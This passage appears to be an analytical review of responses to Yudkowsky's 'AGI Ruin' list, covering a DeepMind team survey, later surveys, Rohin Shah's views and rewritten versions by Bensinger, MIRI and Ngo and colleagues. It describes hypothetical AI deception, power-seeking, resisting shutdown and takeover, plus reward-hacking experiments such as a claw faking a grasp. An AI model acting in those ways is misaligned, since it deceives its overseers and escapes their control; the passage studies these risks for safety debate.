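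Christiano's estimate that about half overlap seems fair, and it gives a very rough idea of how many difficulties Yudkowsky left out. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them and counting how many of a second catch carry the mark. By the same method, if half of the ELK difficulties were already among Yudkowsky's 20, then his 20 would be about half of those that researchers knew, which would make about 40 in all. But the method assumes that the two lists are independent. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued with each other for years and probably noticed many of the same problems, so the true number may well be higher.

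The comparison shows that other people could describe technical difficulties of this kind, sometimes more carefully. It doesn't show that they could have written the whole list, because the ten difficulties don't cover rival AI developers, pivotal acts or the state of the field. It also doesn't show who had each idea first. In item 41, Yudkowsky asks for someone who could have written the list without prompting, and nobody who had spent years talking to him could prove they met this condition.

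On a strict reading, Yudkowsky might not meet it either. When a reader doubted his statement that he had started from the null string, he amended it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He named five people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who could be said to have told him the subject was important. He said none of them had argued him out of anything.

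One researcher quoted anonymously in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* was blunter than Christiano. They claimed that they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often "literally" had. They thought the list added little to existing work, except that it might shock people into action. That claim doesn't cover the arguments they rejected, which a sceptic would find hardest to reconstruct. A colleague mostly accepted item 41, but thought that reading the list could be one of several things that together produce a good researcher. Mowshowitz was also partly persuaded, but did not think anyone could be confident that there were no other capable people.

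### The lists that stayed private

The researcher who told Yudkowsky about his private list of disagreements was a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment. He found that the list shared eleven points with Christiano's post, including doubts about pivotal acts, fast takeoff and item 32. Unlike both men, he thought some companies might have to solve alignment problems before they could sell anything, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. He also questioned the demand that researchers discover the danger for themselves. He knew of no other field that required this, and noted that nobody expects climate scientists to have worked out independently that climate change would be a problem.

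He also suggested that Yudkowsky was the only one to write such a list simply because other researchers didn't think it would be especially helpful and had better things to do.

Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept his list private. He wondered whether people had been waiting for Christiano to object first, much as he believed others had started to speak more gloomily about AI only after he did. The student gave his reasons in order of importance. A proper post would have taken a lot of work. He was unknown and feared being dismissed as a conceited newcomer. He expected somebody better established to write a better reply, and Christiano did. He worried about looking stupid. He was also angry about the list he would have been replying to, which he considered unhelpful or worse, and he thought his anger would show. The last reason, which he weighted at about 1 per cent, was that he would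 soon be teaching a course at Harvard on MIRI's approach to decision theory and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture.

Others in the thread had also held back from posting their ideas. Turner had a document on his theory of how values form, which had made sense to perhaps ten people, and he worried that a poor explanation would put everyone else off a good idea. Another researcher disagreed with several parts of the list but thought nobody could judge those disagreements without understanding a theory that the researcher had not finished writing up. One person had stopped posting half-finished ideas because readers ignored them. Another said they would never post their questions on LessWrong because of Yudkowsky's condescending tone, but someone else trusted him more because he was blunt. A reader who seldom posted guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered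 more than fear.

These accounts make it harder to conclude that no one else could have written the list just because no one else had. If twenty people could have written it, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so during the five years when Yudkowsky was busy with other work, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of them did. Yudkowsky was able to write it throughout that time, and by his own account he nearly published nothing.

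The thread can't show how many other private lists there were, or whether most of their writers agreed with Christiano. Someone too nervous to publish a disagreement may have been too nervous to join the discussion, and people who agreed with Yudkowsky had less reason to write anything down. Hardly anyone would volunteer that they had kept quiet because they couldn't have written such a list. The student also described his own list only after reading Christiano's post, which may have influenced which of his points he counted as the same as Christiano's.

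A lack of public replies is probably least informative on the most sensitive subjects. Mowshowitz wrote that he wouldn't publish a pivotal act he thought would work, so he did not take the lack of public suggestions as strong evidence for item 7. Lawsen, who had seen a draft of the list a couple of months before it came out and had responded to that too, had some ideas about how to make the problems in item 14 appear before AIs were dangerous. He planned to write them up but be careful about who saw them, because some of the information could be hazardous.

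## A survey of eight DeepMind researchers, argument by argument

Christiano, Turner, Mowshowitz and Lawsen answered Yudkowsky under their own names, and other people admitted that they had kept their objections private. In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of his whole list anonymously. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the team, ran the survey and posted the results on LessWrong as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The ratings show which items the researchers accepted. Their comments are more revealing, because the researchers repeatedly accept one of Yudkowsky's statements but not the conclusion he draws from it.

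### How the survey worked

The team had already discussed the list to work out which arguments worried its members most and what these meant for their research. For the survey, each item had a label of a few words and a summary of one or two sentences, usually copied from the parts Yudkowsky had bolded. Respondents could choose "agree", "mostly agree", "mostly disagree", "disagree" or "unclear", and add comments. All eight had read the original list at some point, but some had the original text in front of them when they gave their opinions and others had only the summaries.

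Summarizing the arguments probably affected some of the answers. In the original item 3, Yudkowsky says that people can gather information from weaker systems before the first critical try. The summary includes only the claim that they must get alignment right on that try. Two respondents called the item misleading and cited Christiano's objection about learning from earlier failures. Someone who had just reread the original might have pressed that objection less strongly.

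The labels caused trouble too. Yudkowsky argues in item 5 that people can't save themselves by building a very weak system, such as a sponge. Its label was "Narrow AI is insufficient", but a narrow AI can be extremely strong at one thing, as chess programs are. The three respondents who disagreed with the item all wrote about what narrow systems might do.

The results tables sort the ratings for each item from agree to disagree, so that nobody can trace one person's answers across items. This protects the respondents, but it also hides which opinions the same person holds. Yudkowsky's argument, for example, needs both item 4, that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, and item 7, that no weak pivotal act exists. If four of the eight respondents accepted each item, the tables would look the same whether the same four accepted both or nobody did.

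### Where the eight agreed and disagreed

Krakovna and her colleagues picked out the items with the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most division. Fourteen items fell into none of these groups.

| Response | Items |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | 1, 2, 8, 14, 16, 18, 23, 28, 36 |
| Most disagreement | 6, 24, 39, 42 |
| Most division | 4, 5, 7, 9, 13, 15, 17, 21, 22, 30, 32, 33, 35, 38, 41, 43 |
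| None of these | 3, 10–12, 19, 20, 25–27, 29, 31, 34, 37, 40 |

The team largely agreed that AI won't stop at the human level (1), that a sufficiently capable AI could easily take over (2), and that training an AI on a target doesn't instil that target (16). Yudkowsky supports items 1, 8 and 16 mainly with an analogy or example. Researchers who accept a claim on so little argument probably believed it already, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that these items were common ground in the field before he wrote them down.

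The case for near-certain doom depends chiefly on items 3, 4, 7, 10 and 21, none of which is among the nine that drew the most agreement. Items 4, 7 and 21 are among the most divisive. Of the four people who commented on item 4, three chose "unclear" and one mostly disagreed. One thought cooperation between Western AI labs was feasible and might be enough to buy time, or even to end the period of greatest danger. Another thought worldwide cooperation was very unlikely but pointed out that extreme things can happen in politics in extreme enough circumstances.

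The only researcher who commented on item 10 disagreed with it, asking why developers would rely on good behaviour carrying over from safe conditions to dangerous ones when they could train the AI for the behaviour they want in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky answers that a fatal mistake leaves nobody to correct it, so the objection holds only if developers can reproduce the dangerous conditions without killing anyone.

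On item 21, the claim that abilities outlast good intentions, one respondent mostly agreed but took some hope from the fact that people manage to apply their values in unfamiliar situations. Soares's version of this argument is called the "sharp left turn". In the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI ruin, the sharp left turn* (2023), Krakovna said her colleagues had each understood it differently, so she helped split it into three claims: an AI's abilities improve very suddenly, alignment methods then stop working, and people can't see this coming or step in. She also found no account of how the sudden change would happen inside a machine-learning system, only the analogy with human evolution. When members of one team read the same argument differently, their ratings partly reflect which version each had in mind.

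Small differences in wording also mattered. Items 13 and 14 are both about problems that appear only once AI is dangerous, yet the team mostly accepted 14 and split over 13. As summarized, item 14 is the weaker claim that "some" problems "could" first appear at that stage, while item 13 is the claim that "many" will not appear naturally before it. One respondent who accepted item 14 still called it "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar problems in advance.

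The team seems to have misread item 39, one of the four items with the most disagreement. In it, Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to teach people to notice fatal problems without being argued into it. Most of the team replied that nobody needs to come up with every argument alone to make progress, and one thought every existing research field proved this. Their reply is sound, but it is closer to a response to item 41, on who could have written the list. The team also doubted that many people in the field were confusing the two plans for a safe AGI that he describes in item 24, and they didn't think humanity needs the kind of plan he seemed to have in mind in item 42.

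### Accepting the sentence and rejecting the point

Respondents used the word "misleading" or "misleadingly" about eight items: 3, 14, 20, 23, 25, 26, 27 and 32. Each time, the respondent had chosen "mostly agree". One person may have written most of these comments, but other respondents made similar complaints in other words.

All four people who commented on item 3 mostly agreed with it. One said that if "dangerous" means that failure leads to extinction, the item is a truism. The same respondent thought it possible, though unlikely, that a failed attempt at alignment would be less final than running an AI that nobody had tried to align. Another said that getting alignment right on the critical try might depend heavily on holding back the AI's abilities until people were ready, which turns the item into advice about how fast to proceed. None of the four denied that there would be a critical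 try or treated it as a reason to expect failure.

By contrast, the team rejected item 6, on the need for a pivotal act, although they accepted much of the thinking behind it. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a small group has to do it alone and in one stroke. The respondent who mostly agreed thought an understandable strategy carried out at human speed would probably be enough. Another thought humans could end that period without an AGI.

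The longest comment in the survey is about this item. The respondent listed better uses for an AGI than a pivotal act, such as explaining the risks of misalignment, devising better regulation and speeding up alignment research. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny group that has to save the world from everyone else, but the respondent thought it more likely that a tiny group would want to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and the vast majority of people would oppose it. A reader objected that explaining the risk helps only if it eventually stops everyone who could build such an AGI. The objection is fair and leads back to item 4, because the respondent's alternative works only if governments can enforce what most people want.

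Krakovna said in the 2023 interview that her team had disagreed with the pivotal act more than with almost anything else on the list. She thought that deploying one's own AGI to stop all the others was "a pretty dangerous thing to do", and that the term implies there is no other way. In a comment under the survey, she explained that the disagreement was mainly about facts, because most of the team thought such an act was unlikely to be necessary. They also disliked what the idea might encourage people to do. A colleague added that the team was claiming only that other strategies would reduce the risk more, not that it could reduce the risk to zero.

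This dispute over pivotal acts affected at least four other items. One respondent agreed with item 7 if "pivotal act" means a single, powerful move that changes the whole situation, the kind the team didn't think necessary. Another agreed if the aim was to prevent any other AGI from ever existing, and a third had reservations about cooperation. Comments on items 9, 11 and 30 also object to the idea of a pivotal act. Counting how many of the 43 items the team rejected would therefore count the same disagreement several times.

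Item 23, summarised as the claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", is among the nine items with the most agreement. Yudkowsky's argument that this leads to disaster also requires powerful AIs to be consequentialist, choosing their actions by their results. One respondent accepted the claim in the summary but disagreed with what they took to be his view, that everything tends towards pure consequentialism. Another mostly agreed and thought that people could avoid building "arbitrarily consequentialist systems". The team was working on corrigible AI at the time and hoped to make it feasible by avoiding such systems.

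Ngo had been least sure of his premise about AGIs' goals, and in their comments the DeepMind researchers doubted almost the same point. From the ratings alone, item 23 would seem to be one of Yudkowsky's most successful arguments.

### Why one rating was not enough

Krakovna and her colleagues noticed this problem themselves. They wrote that people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with how much it added to the risk, and that many of these cases ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". They wished they had collected separate scores for the statement and its implications.

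A second score might have revealed much more about responses to item 26, on the limited use of finding murderous plans in a medium-strength AI. All four people who commented on it mostly agreed but objected to what Yudkowsky seemed to be implying. One thought that conclusive proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would "massively" change the situation, as Lawsen had also argued that month. Another hoped that interpretability would prevent developers from ending up with such a system.

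One researcher might fully accept a statement but think it hardly matters, while another has no idea whether it is true but would be terrified if it were. Both might answer "unclear". Separate scores for agreement and importance would show how their views differ. The distinction matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's list, because a reader can accept most of its sentences and still think that humanity has a good chance.

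Some items were also hard to rate. One respondent disagreed with item 43, that too few people have noticed the danger, but said that anybody who thinks doom is less likely basically has to disagree with it, and that the item contains no real argument to respond to. On item 38, about whether the field works on the problems that matter, two people said they couldn't judge because it depended on who counts as part of the field.

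### What eight colleagues can show

With only eight respondents, the survey can show that a claim is far from unanimous, but it can't establish which of two items with similar support is more widely accepted. Even if eight researchers picked at random from a large field all accepted an item, the share of the field that accepts it could be as low as about 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they split four to four, the share could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

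The eight respondents were volunteers from the 20 to 25 or so people working on alignment at DeepMind at the time, not a random sample. They had discussed the list beforehand. They had also read Christiano's reply, since comments on items 3 and 35 cite his disagreements by number, and a comment on item 23 refers to something else he had written. Where they agree with him, they may partly be repeating him. All eight had taken jobs at a company that was trying to build AGI, which someone who shared Yudkowsky's view of the odds might well have refused to do. A survey of MIRI's staff would surely have produced different answers.

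The ratings may not have been very stable. One reader argued that the team was most likely to be wrong about item 33, on how alien an AI's thinking is, because an AI that thinks much faster than people would soon develop concepts that humans don't share. A team member replied that they couldn't remember their rating but would now choose "unclear". They expected AIs to have many alien concepts but also ordinary ones, such as "am I deceiving the humans?", that interpretability researchers could hope to find.

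Two earlier surveys had reached more people. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* went to staff at DeepMind and five other organisations, including MIRI and OpenAI. Both are better guides to how worried the field was. But the 2020 survey asked which disasters researchers found most likely, and a researcher can pick a disaster without accepting any particular argument for it. The eight DeepMind responses, though few, remain the best evidence of researchers' opinions on Yudkowsky's own items.

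### Krakovna's review, and the surveys that came later

Krakovna reviewed the survey around the end of 2023. She was glad to have run it and thought the pattern of agreement probably still held for the team, perhaps with a slight shift towards disagreement. She was guessing, since she hadn't repeated the survey. A few people had asked for her template, but as far as she could tell no other group had used it. She still wanted to see a version with separate scores for each statement and its implications.

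She also revisited several questions that the team had thought were behind its disagreements. She was somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation because governments had started to take the risks more seriously. AIs seemed to be getting useful for alignment research a little sooner than they were getting good at deception, though she warned that this could change. She found the best language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", which supports the colleagues who had accepted item 23 but denied that every capable AI must be of the dangerous kind.

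In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she still put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10 per cent, and said that her main worry was misaligned AI seeking power. She based about 60 per cent of her view on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on examples from real systems.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, a later report by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, covered about 125 alignment researchers, including their personalities and their opinions on topics in the field. Even after Ngo and Yudkowsky had published, the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought many of the field's ideas existed "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations", and talked to 17 experts for that reason.

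A later survey included a question similar to the arguments on Yudkowsky's list. In 2026, CaML, an organisation that works on making AI systems compassionate, asked 14 researchers, and then the public, whether deceptive AIs will evade tools that read a network's internals. It published the answers in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*. Among the public voters, 84 per cent agreed. The researchers were split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One of them thought it would happen only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI great influence over training. That view is close to Yudkowsky's item 27, which is about training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts.

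The result is weak evidence about alignment researchers in general. By one reader's count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. CaML also had a problem much like Krakovna's, because someone who had thought hard and judged the chances to be even would choose the same middle value as someone who had no idea.

In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked about the overall risk. Its 59 respondents gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, whether or not AI was the cause. Individual answers ran from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people said 70 or more, but even the highest answer was below the near-certainty in "AGI Ruin". The respondents were all attending one invitation-only event, and a critic guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of the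 thinking on the subject. Another critic suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest dissenters from each camp, and named Yudkowsky as one of them.

### Rohin Shah's view in December 2025

Rohin Shah, who found Ngo's report a good case for AI risk in 2020, now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 4 December 2025. Speaking only for himself, Shah said he knew of no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, although several arguments make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

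As an example, he said that developers may well accidentally reward an AI for deceiving them, but are unlikely to train it on tasks that last longer than a week or a month. He expected such an AI to learn to cheat for a high score within that time, whereas taking over the world makes sense only for a goal that extends much further into the future. He conceded that short-term deceit might develop into long-term ambition, but thought nobody should predict this by default. Ngo had raised the same possibility in 2020, using a comparison with human evolution.

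Shah also expects people to see many of the problems early and to practise on them. In *rohinmshah's shortform* on LessWrong, he discussed the saying that people get only one try. The sensible part, he thought, was that methods must at some point carry over from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can. He thought this step was much smaller than the step from Gemini 3, Google's model of late 2025, to superintelligence. His answer to item 3 is therefore close to the one his colleagues gave in 2022.

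In the same discussion, Shah rejected the demand for a plan, which is the subject of item 42. He wrote that his plan, if he had one, was to keep forecasting the risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. A reader called this extremely vague and said that large, important projects usually have a roadmap. Shah replied that in his experience this was true only of projects of up to about ten person-years of research. His approach suits problems that give some warning, but it would help much less with the kind in item 14, which first appear when an AI can already kill people.

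In the interview, Shah declined to go through Yudkowsky's case. He called it "a very deep worldview" and said that whenever he argued against one part, another part seemed to give that part a different meaning. He accepted the case as a reason to think misaligned goals are plausible, but still couldn't see how Yudkowsky concluded that they are extremely likely. Shah knew Yudkowsky's arguments from more than the list, because he had debated Yudkowsky directly in the chats that MIRI published.

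## Shorter and revised versions for new readers, and what they changed

Shah found Yudkowsky's case hard to pin down even after debating him directly. Newcomers had more basic trouble with the list because it was long and in no clear order, and because Yudkowsky assumed they already knew why a powerful AI might turn on people. Others soon began rewriting it, and MIRI eventually did too. A reader condensed Ngo's report, and Ngo turned it into a research paper. All these versions are easier to follow than the originals, but hardly any makes quite the same argument.

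### The list in a new order

*Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a LessWrong post, finds *AGI Ruin* longer and less organised than ideal. It groups Yudkowsky's points under four headings: why people need to solve alignment, why it is hard, which techniques exist, and what is wrong with the field. In item 6 of the original, Yudkowsky says a pivotal act is necessary, but he doesn't explain until items 8 and 9 why any AGI able to perform one is dangerous. The summary's order helps because it explains the danger first, so readers can see the dilemma when they reach the pivotal act. But it also moves the point about the first critical try, which Yudkowsky calls the source of practically all the real lethality, from third place to somewhere in the middle.

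The summary cuts much of the reasoning. Yudkowsky appeals to human evolution in four items, but the summary never mentions it. It keeps only one sentence of item 16, that outer optimisation "doesn't always lead to inner optimization in that direction". From item 21, it drops the point that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, and keeps only the conclusion that alignment won't generalise as well as ability. The summary does add some illustrations, such as a cleaning robot that closes its eye to avoid seeing any mess. But a newcomer who read only the summary would have a list of premises and few arguments for them, roughly as Ben Goertzel did in 2010.

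The summary also sounds less certain. It says people will "probably only get one chance" and "might need" a pivotal act, whereas Yudkowsky says they must get alignment right on the first critical try and must carry out the act. It calls survival unlikely, while he puts the probability of everyone dying at roughly 1. The softer wording is probably closer to what most researchers believed, but it understates how sure Yudkowsky was.

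A commenter who wanted a version fit for technology executives and generals recommended cutting the section on pivotal acts because it was "wildly inappropriate" for that audience. The author kept the section, which he or she thought was a key part of the original, but removed the example of burning all the GPUs and redefined a pivotal act as any action that is hard to carry out and "significantly reduces existential risk". This is a much weaker idea than Yudkowsky's, since a well-enforced treaty would count, and so might the better regulation that one DeepMind researcher had proposed as an alternative to a pivotal act. Many people who rejected item 6 could accept it in this form.

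### Ten reasons that start from the basics

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, used to refer people to the list when he wanted to explain why he was so worried. But it was fairly long, and he thought it stressed open technical problems over "the basics". In April 2023 he wrote down ten basic reasons:

1. Once people can build an AI that does science as well as humans do, it will probably far surpass them at once or very soon.
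2. The danger comes from any plan powerful enough to achieve something extremely hard, rather than from self-awareness or some mysterious property of agents.
3. Current machine learning is on course to produce something more like a randomly chosen plan than a plan made by very clever people.
4. Human values depend on complicated machinery in the brain, which an AI won't acquire just because someone raises it like a child.
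5. Such an AI could well be 5 or 15 years away, and probably isn't 50.
6. Nobody knows how to align it.
7. People should expect novel, complex software to go wrong in ways they didn't foresee.
8. Neither the field of machine learning nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously.
9. Developers can't see what their AIs are thinking, and mostly train them on behaviour that stands in for what they really want.
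10. People lack many abilities they would need, such as checking that an AI designing nanotechnology is thinking only about one particular room.

Bensinger compresses most of Yudkowsky's technical items into the sixth, ninth and tenth reasons. Much of the rest covers things Yudkowsky had taken for granted, and the most important addition is the second reason. Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, from all the plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He argues that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans for something that hard usually work better if they also include gathering resources and removing possible threats.

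This gives readers an argument that the list barely makes, and it avoids the question of what it means for an AI to have a goal, which Ngo had struggled with. But it also brings back a step that Ngo had left out, which is to reason from a mind drawn at random. Goertzel's version of the "Scary Idea" began this way, and Ben Garfinkel had objected to this kind of inference because manufacturers, for example, don't pick aeroplane designs at random.

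Bensinger answers that objection with his third reason. He says that developers are building powerful general search processes, and that even an AI trained to imitate people need not resemble them, just as a program can predict clouds without being a cloud. This shows that such an AI might be very unlike a person, but not that training picks plans almost at random, which the second reason depends on.

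A reader objected that without physical experiments, which take time, an AI could discover much less than Bensinger supposed. The reply was that an AI could learn a great deal from data already on the internet, but that waiting for experiments might delay disaster by some months. Bensinger was also less certain than Yudkowsky, calling the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless" and saying that if he were totally confident of failure, he wouldn't be trying to prevent it. He added that having many routes to disaster doesn't prove disaster is likely, since NASA usually launches its rockets successfully even though many things have to go right.

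### The revised list on MIRI's site

MIRI has its own edition of the list on its site under the short name "AGI Ruin", credited to Yudkowsky and last updated on 21 May 2025. According to a note, the text is the 2022 list with a shortened final section, various edits, and additions from Yudkowsky's 2016 essay "So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition".

In 2022 Yudkowsky told readers who didn't know the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence that they needed a different introduction. The new edition explains both, mainly through the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could use. Until it was almost certain of winning, it would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly. At least some of this explanation came from the 2016 essay, so it was already public in 2022.

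The explanation makes the list clearer and partly answers an early reader's complaint that Yudkowsky never argued that an AGI would try to kill everyone. But the example starts with a machine that already wants as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't explain why training would produce an AI with any goal on that scale, so the premise Ngo thought weakest still has little support.

MIRI made a more delicate change to item 6:

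| | The 2022 list | MIRI's 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "We need to align the performance of some large task" | "Success in AI alignment means aligning the performance of some large task" |
| Name of the task | "Pivotal act" | "Pivotal use" |
| Who has to do it | Whoever has AGI while few others do | The same |
| Example | Burning all GPUs, which Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate | The same |

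The new opening turns a demand into a definition of success, though in the next sentence whoever has AGI still "must execute" the task. "Use" also sounds less like a coup than "act" does. But the revision keeps the idea that Christiano and the DeepMind team had objected to, that one small group should do something so drastic. MIRI also left "pivotal act" in items 11 and 30, where newcomers will meet it without a definition. The LessWrong summary had done the reverse. It kept the name but removed the example, which changed the argument far more.

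MIRI cut the final section more heavily. All 36 technical items remain, but MIRI removed five of the last seven items and took the numbers off the other two. The five removed were the comparison with cynical veterans (37), Yudkowsky's claim to have worked everything out unprompted (39), his doubts about hiring famous geniuses (40), his test of who could have written the list (41), and his complaint that nobody has a plan (42). MIRI also cut a sentence from item 43 saying that a surviving world would not leave one tired man with health problems to point out every lethal flaw, but kept the sentences around it. The revised version keeps Yudkowsky's low opinion of AI safety research and adds a complaint that AGI developers put less effort into foreseeing failures than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

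These cuts don't weaken the technical argument, because none of the 36 items depends on who first thought of them. But they remove a claim that Yudkowsky considered important evidence about humanity's chances and that Hubinger and Christiano had disputed. Without it, the text reads more like an institute's position than one man's testimony.

The new introduction goes further by calling the danger of AGI a fairly commonly accepted view. As evidence, it quotes a public statement, signed by hundreds of scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent could sign that statement, so it lends little support to a list that treats extinction as nearly certain. A newcomer could easily think that the signatories agreed with Yudkowsky.

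MIRI did less to update the list. In 2025, Yudkowsky was still warning about Facebook AI Research and saying that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking.

### MIRI's new introductions and the book

MIRI began to focus on a broad audience in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT started a much wider discussion of extinction risk. As part of this work, it revised the 2022 list and wrote new introductions, including a short briefing in September 2024 and a longer essay that it published on its site in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August.

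MIRI's longer essay, *The Problem*, finally argues at some length that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals. Its main claim is that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. To complete a large project when the world keeps surprising it, a system has to adapt its plans without giving up its aim. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent gets in its way but never stops trying to win. An AI with a project in the real world would likewise treat anyone trying to switch it off as an obstacle.

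This improves on the list, but the example has a weakness. Stockfish plays far better than any human, yet it never tries to obtain a faster computer or stop anyone from closing the program, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the board. So a system can be relentless within a task without having ambitions outside it. MIRI would have to answer that some tasks take so long and involve so much of the outside world that this distinction disappears. In his December 2025 interview, Shah doubted whether training would produce goals that extend that far.

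MIRI keeps the analogy with human evolution but makes it simpler and more careful. It replaces the list's 50,000-year history of modern humans with the example of junk food. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to nourishing food, but stopped doing so when they learned to manufacture sweets. MIRI also admits that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, an objection Yudkowsky had mostly brushed aside in item 15. MIRI argues that the two are still alike in the relevant way, because both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them.

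The essay also includes the first critical try and the distinction between outer and inner alignment. MIRI compares an outer alignment failure to a granted wish that someone regrets, and an inner alignment failure to a summoned demon that doesn't obey. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem because it thinks developers are far from being able to give a superintelligence any wish at all. The essay leaves out the pivotal act, and MIRI instead asks governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

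MIRI also became more specific about probability and timing. In its briefing, MIRI (2024) said it would be surprised if superintelligence were still several decades away. The following February, it said it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were even two decades away. Its research leadership put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent if governments did not respond aggressively and soon. This estimate is compatible with the list's near-certainty, but it depends on what governments do and is easier to compare with other people's estimates.

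*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought the argument to people who don't read LessWrong. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, called the book "distilled, mass-market". The book keeps the main argument of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, with evolution again as the chief analogy: developers grow AIs without understanding them, training doesn't instil the goal it aims at, a superintelligence would defeat humanity by means people can't foresee, and nobody gets a second try. It omits most of the narrower technical points and calls for an international ban instead of a pivotal act. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticised the book, wrote that no single text unifies people worried about AI, but that this one comes closest to a canonical case for doom. They also complained that it offers parables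 and analogies where they had expected evidence. The 2022 list also relied on analogies for several of its most important steps.

### Two ways of rewriting Ngo

Ngo's report was already orderly, so *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, an entry in a contest for summaries, keeps its structure. It presents the four premises as pillars holding up the conclusion, which falls if any one of them does. Each pillar is a stack of smaller claims, with the most basic at the bottom, resting on definitions. An unconvinced reader can therefore say exactly which claim they reject, which is much harder to do with Yudkowsky's list.

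The author asks readers which pillar is weakest but doesn't mention that Ngo was least sure of the second, on large-scale goals. One commenter picked out that pillar anyway, doubting that an AI with large-scale goals is the best way to improve business decisions.

The distilled version also undoes two of Ngo's changes to the standard argument. It presents outer and inner misalignment as two independent problems, and only afterwards adds that Ngo considered this division too simple. And it says that, given instrumental convergence, autonomous AIs with large-scale goals will certainly seek power over people, although Ngo had allowed for an AI whose large-scale goal was to remain subordinate. Writers who condense an unusual argument can easily slip back into the more familiar one, and a newcomer has no way to notice.

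Ngo revised his own report for different newcomers, machine-learning researchers who had never taken the subject seriously. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe earlier writings that focused on deep learning, including Ngo's report, as very informal and hardly connected to the technical literature. Instead of comparing AGI to a second species, they consider a specific way of building it. Developers train one large model to predict data, then adjust it with rewards based on human feedback, the method behind the chatbots of the time. The paper examines what this method would produce if the model were far more capable.

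The first of the paper's three answers is that the model would learn to exploit mistakes in its rewards, but only where it expected nobody to notice. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. To hide such tricks deliberately, a model would need some knowledge of its own situation. Earlier tests for such knowledge had been inconclusive, but Ngo and his co-authors asked GPT-4 difficult questions about how such models are built and trained, and it answered 85 per cent correctly. They add that answering questions when prompted is only a step towards using such knowledge unprompted.

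The second answer is that the model would acquire goals its developers didn't intend. The paper describes an experiment in which a program earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers later supplied more keys than boxes, the program went on skilfully collecting keys it couldn't use. The third answer is that a model with such goals would seek power and conceal this during testing.

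The paper also gives a better reason for item 21 of Yudkowsky's list. Some AIs plan using one part that predicts an action's results and a separate part that scores them. If the scoring part is wrong, improving the predictions makes the system better at achieving the wrong goal. Researchers can build such a system and measure this effect. Yudkowsky's statement that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at bad goals makes much the same point, but doesn't describe anything they could measure.

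Ngo's treatment of goals also changed. In 2020 he had proposed six abilities that make a system agentic. In the paper, a system has a goal if it consistently chooses what to do by predicting whether it will bring about certain outcomes, which the network may represent only implicitly. This definition is shorter and easier to investigate, but according to the paper, how far existing networks planned in this way was an open question. A commenter on an early version found the parts about large-scale goals the least well argued, which suggests that the new version kept the weakest premise from 2020.

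The tone became even more cautious. Ngo had earlier written of humans losing control of their future. In a paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, he and his colleagues said they were examining the "technical difficulty" of training "hypothetical AGI systems". As far as Ngo knew, no major conference in the field had previously accepted a general case that misalignment threatens humanity's existence. One reader still preferred the 2020 report, but Ngo disagreed because he thought the paper's concepts were closer to things people could investigate directly. Both judgements are reasonable, since the report better explains why anyone should worry about AGI and the paper gives a sceptical researcher more to check.

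### A case in four steps

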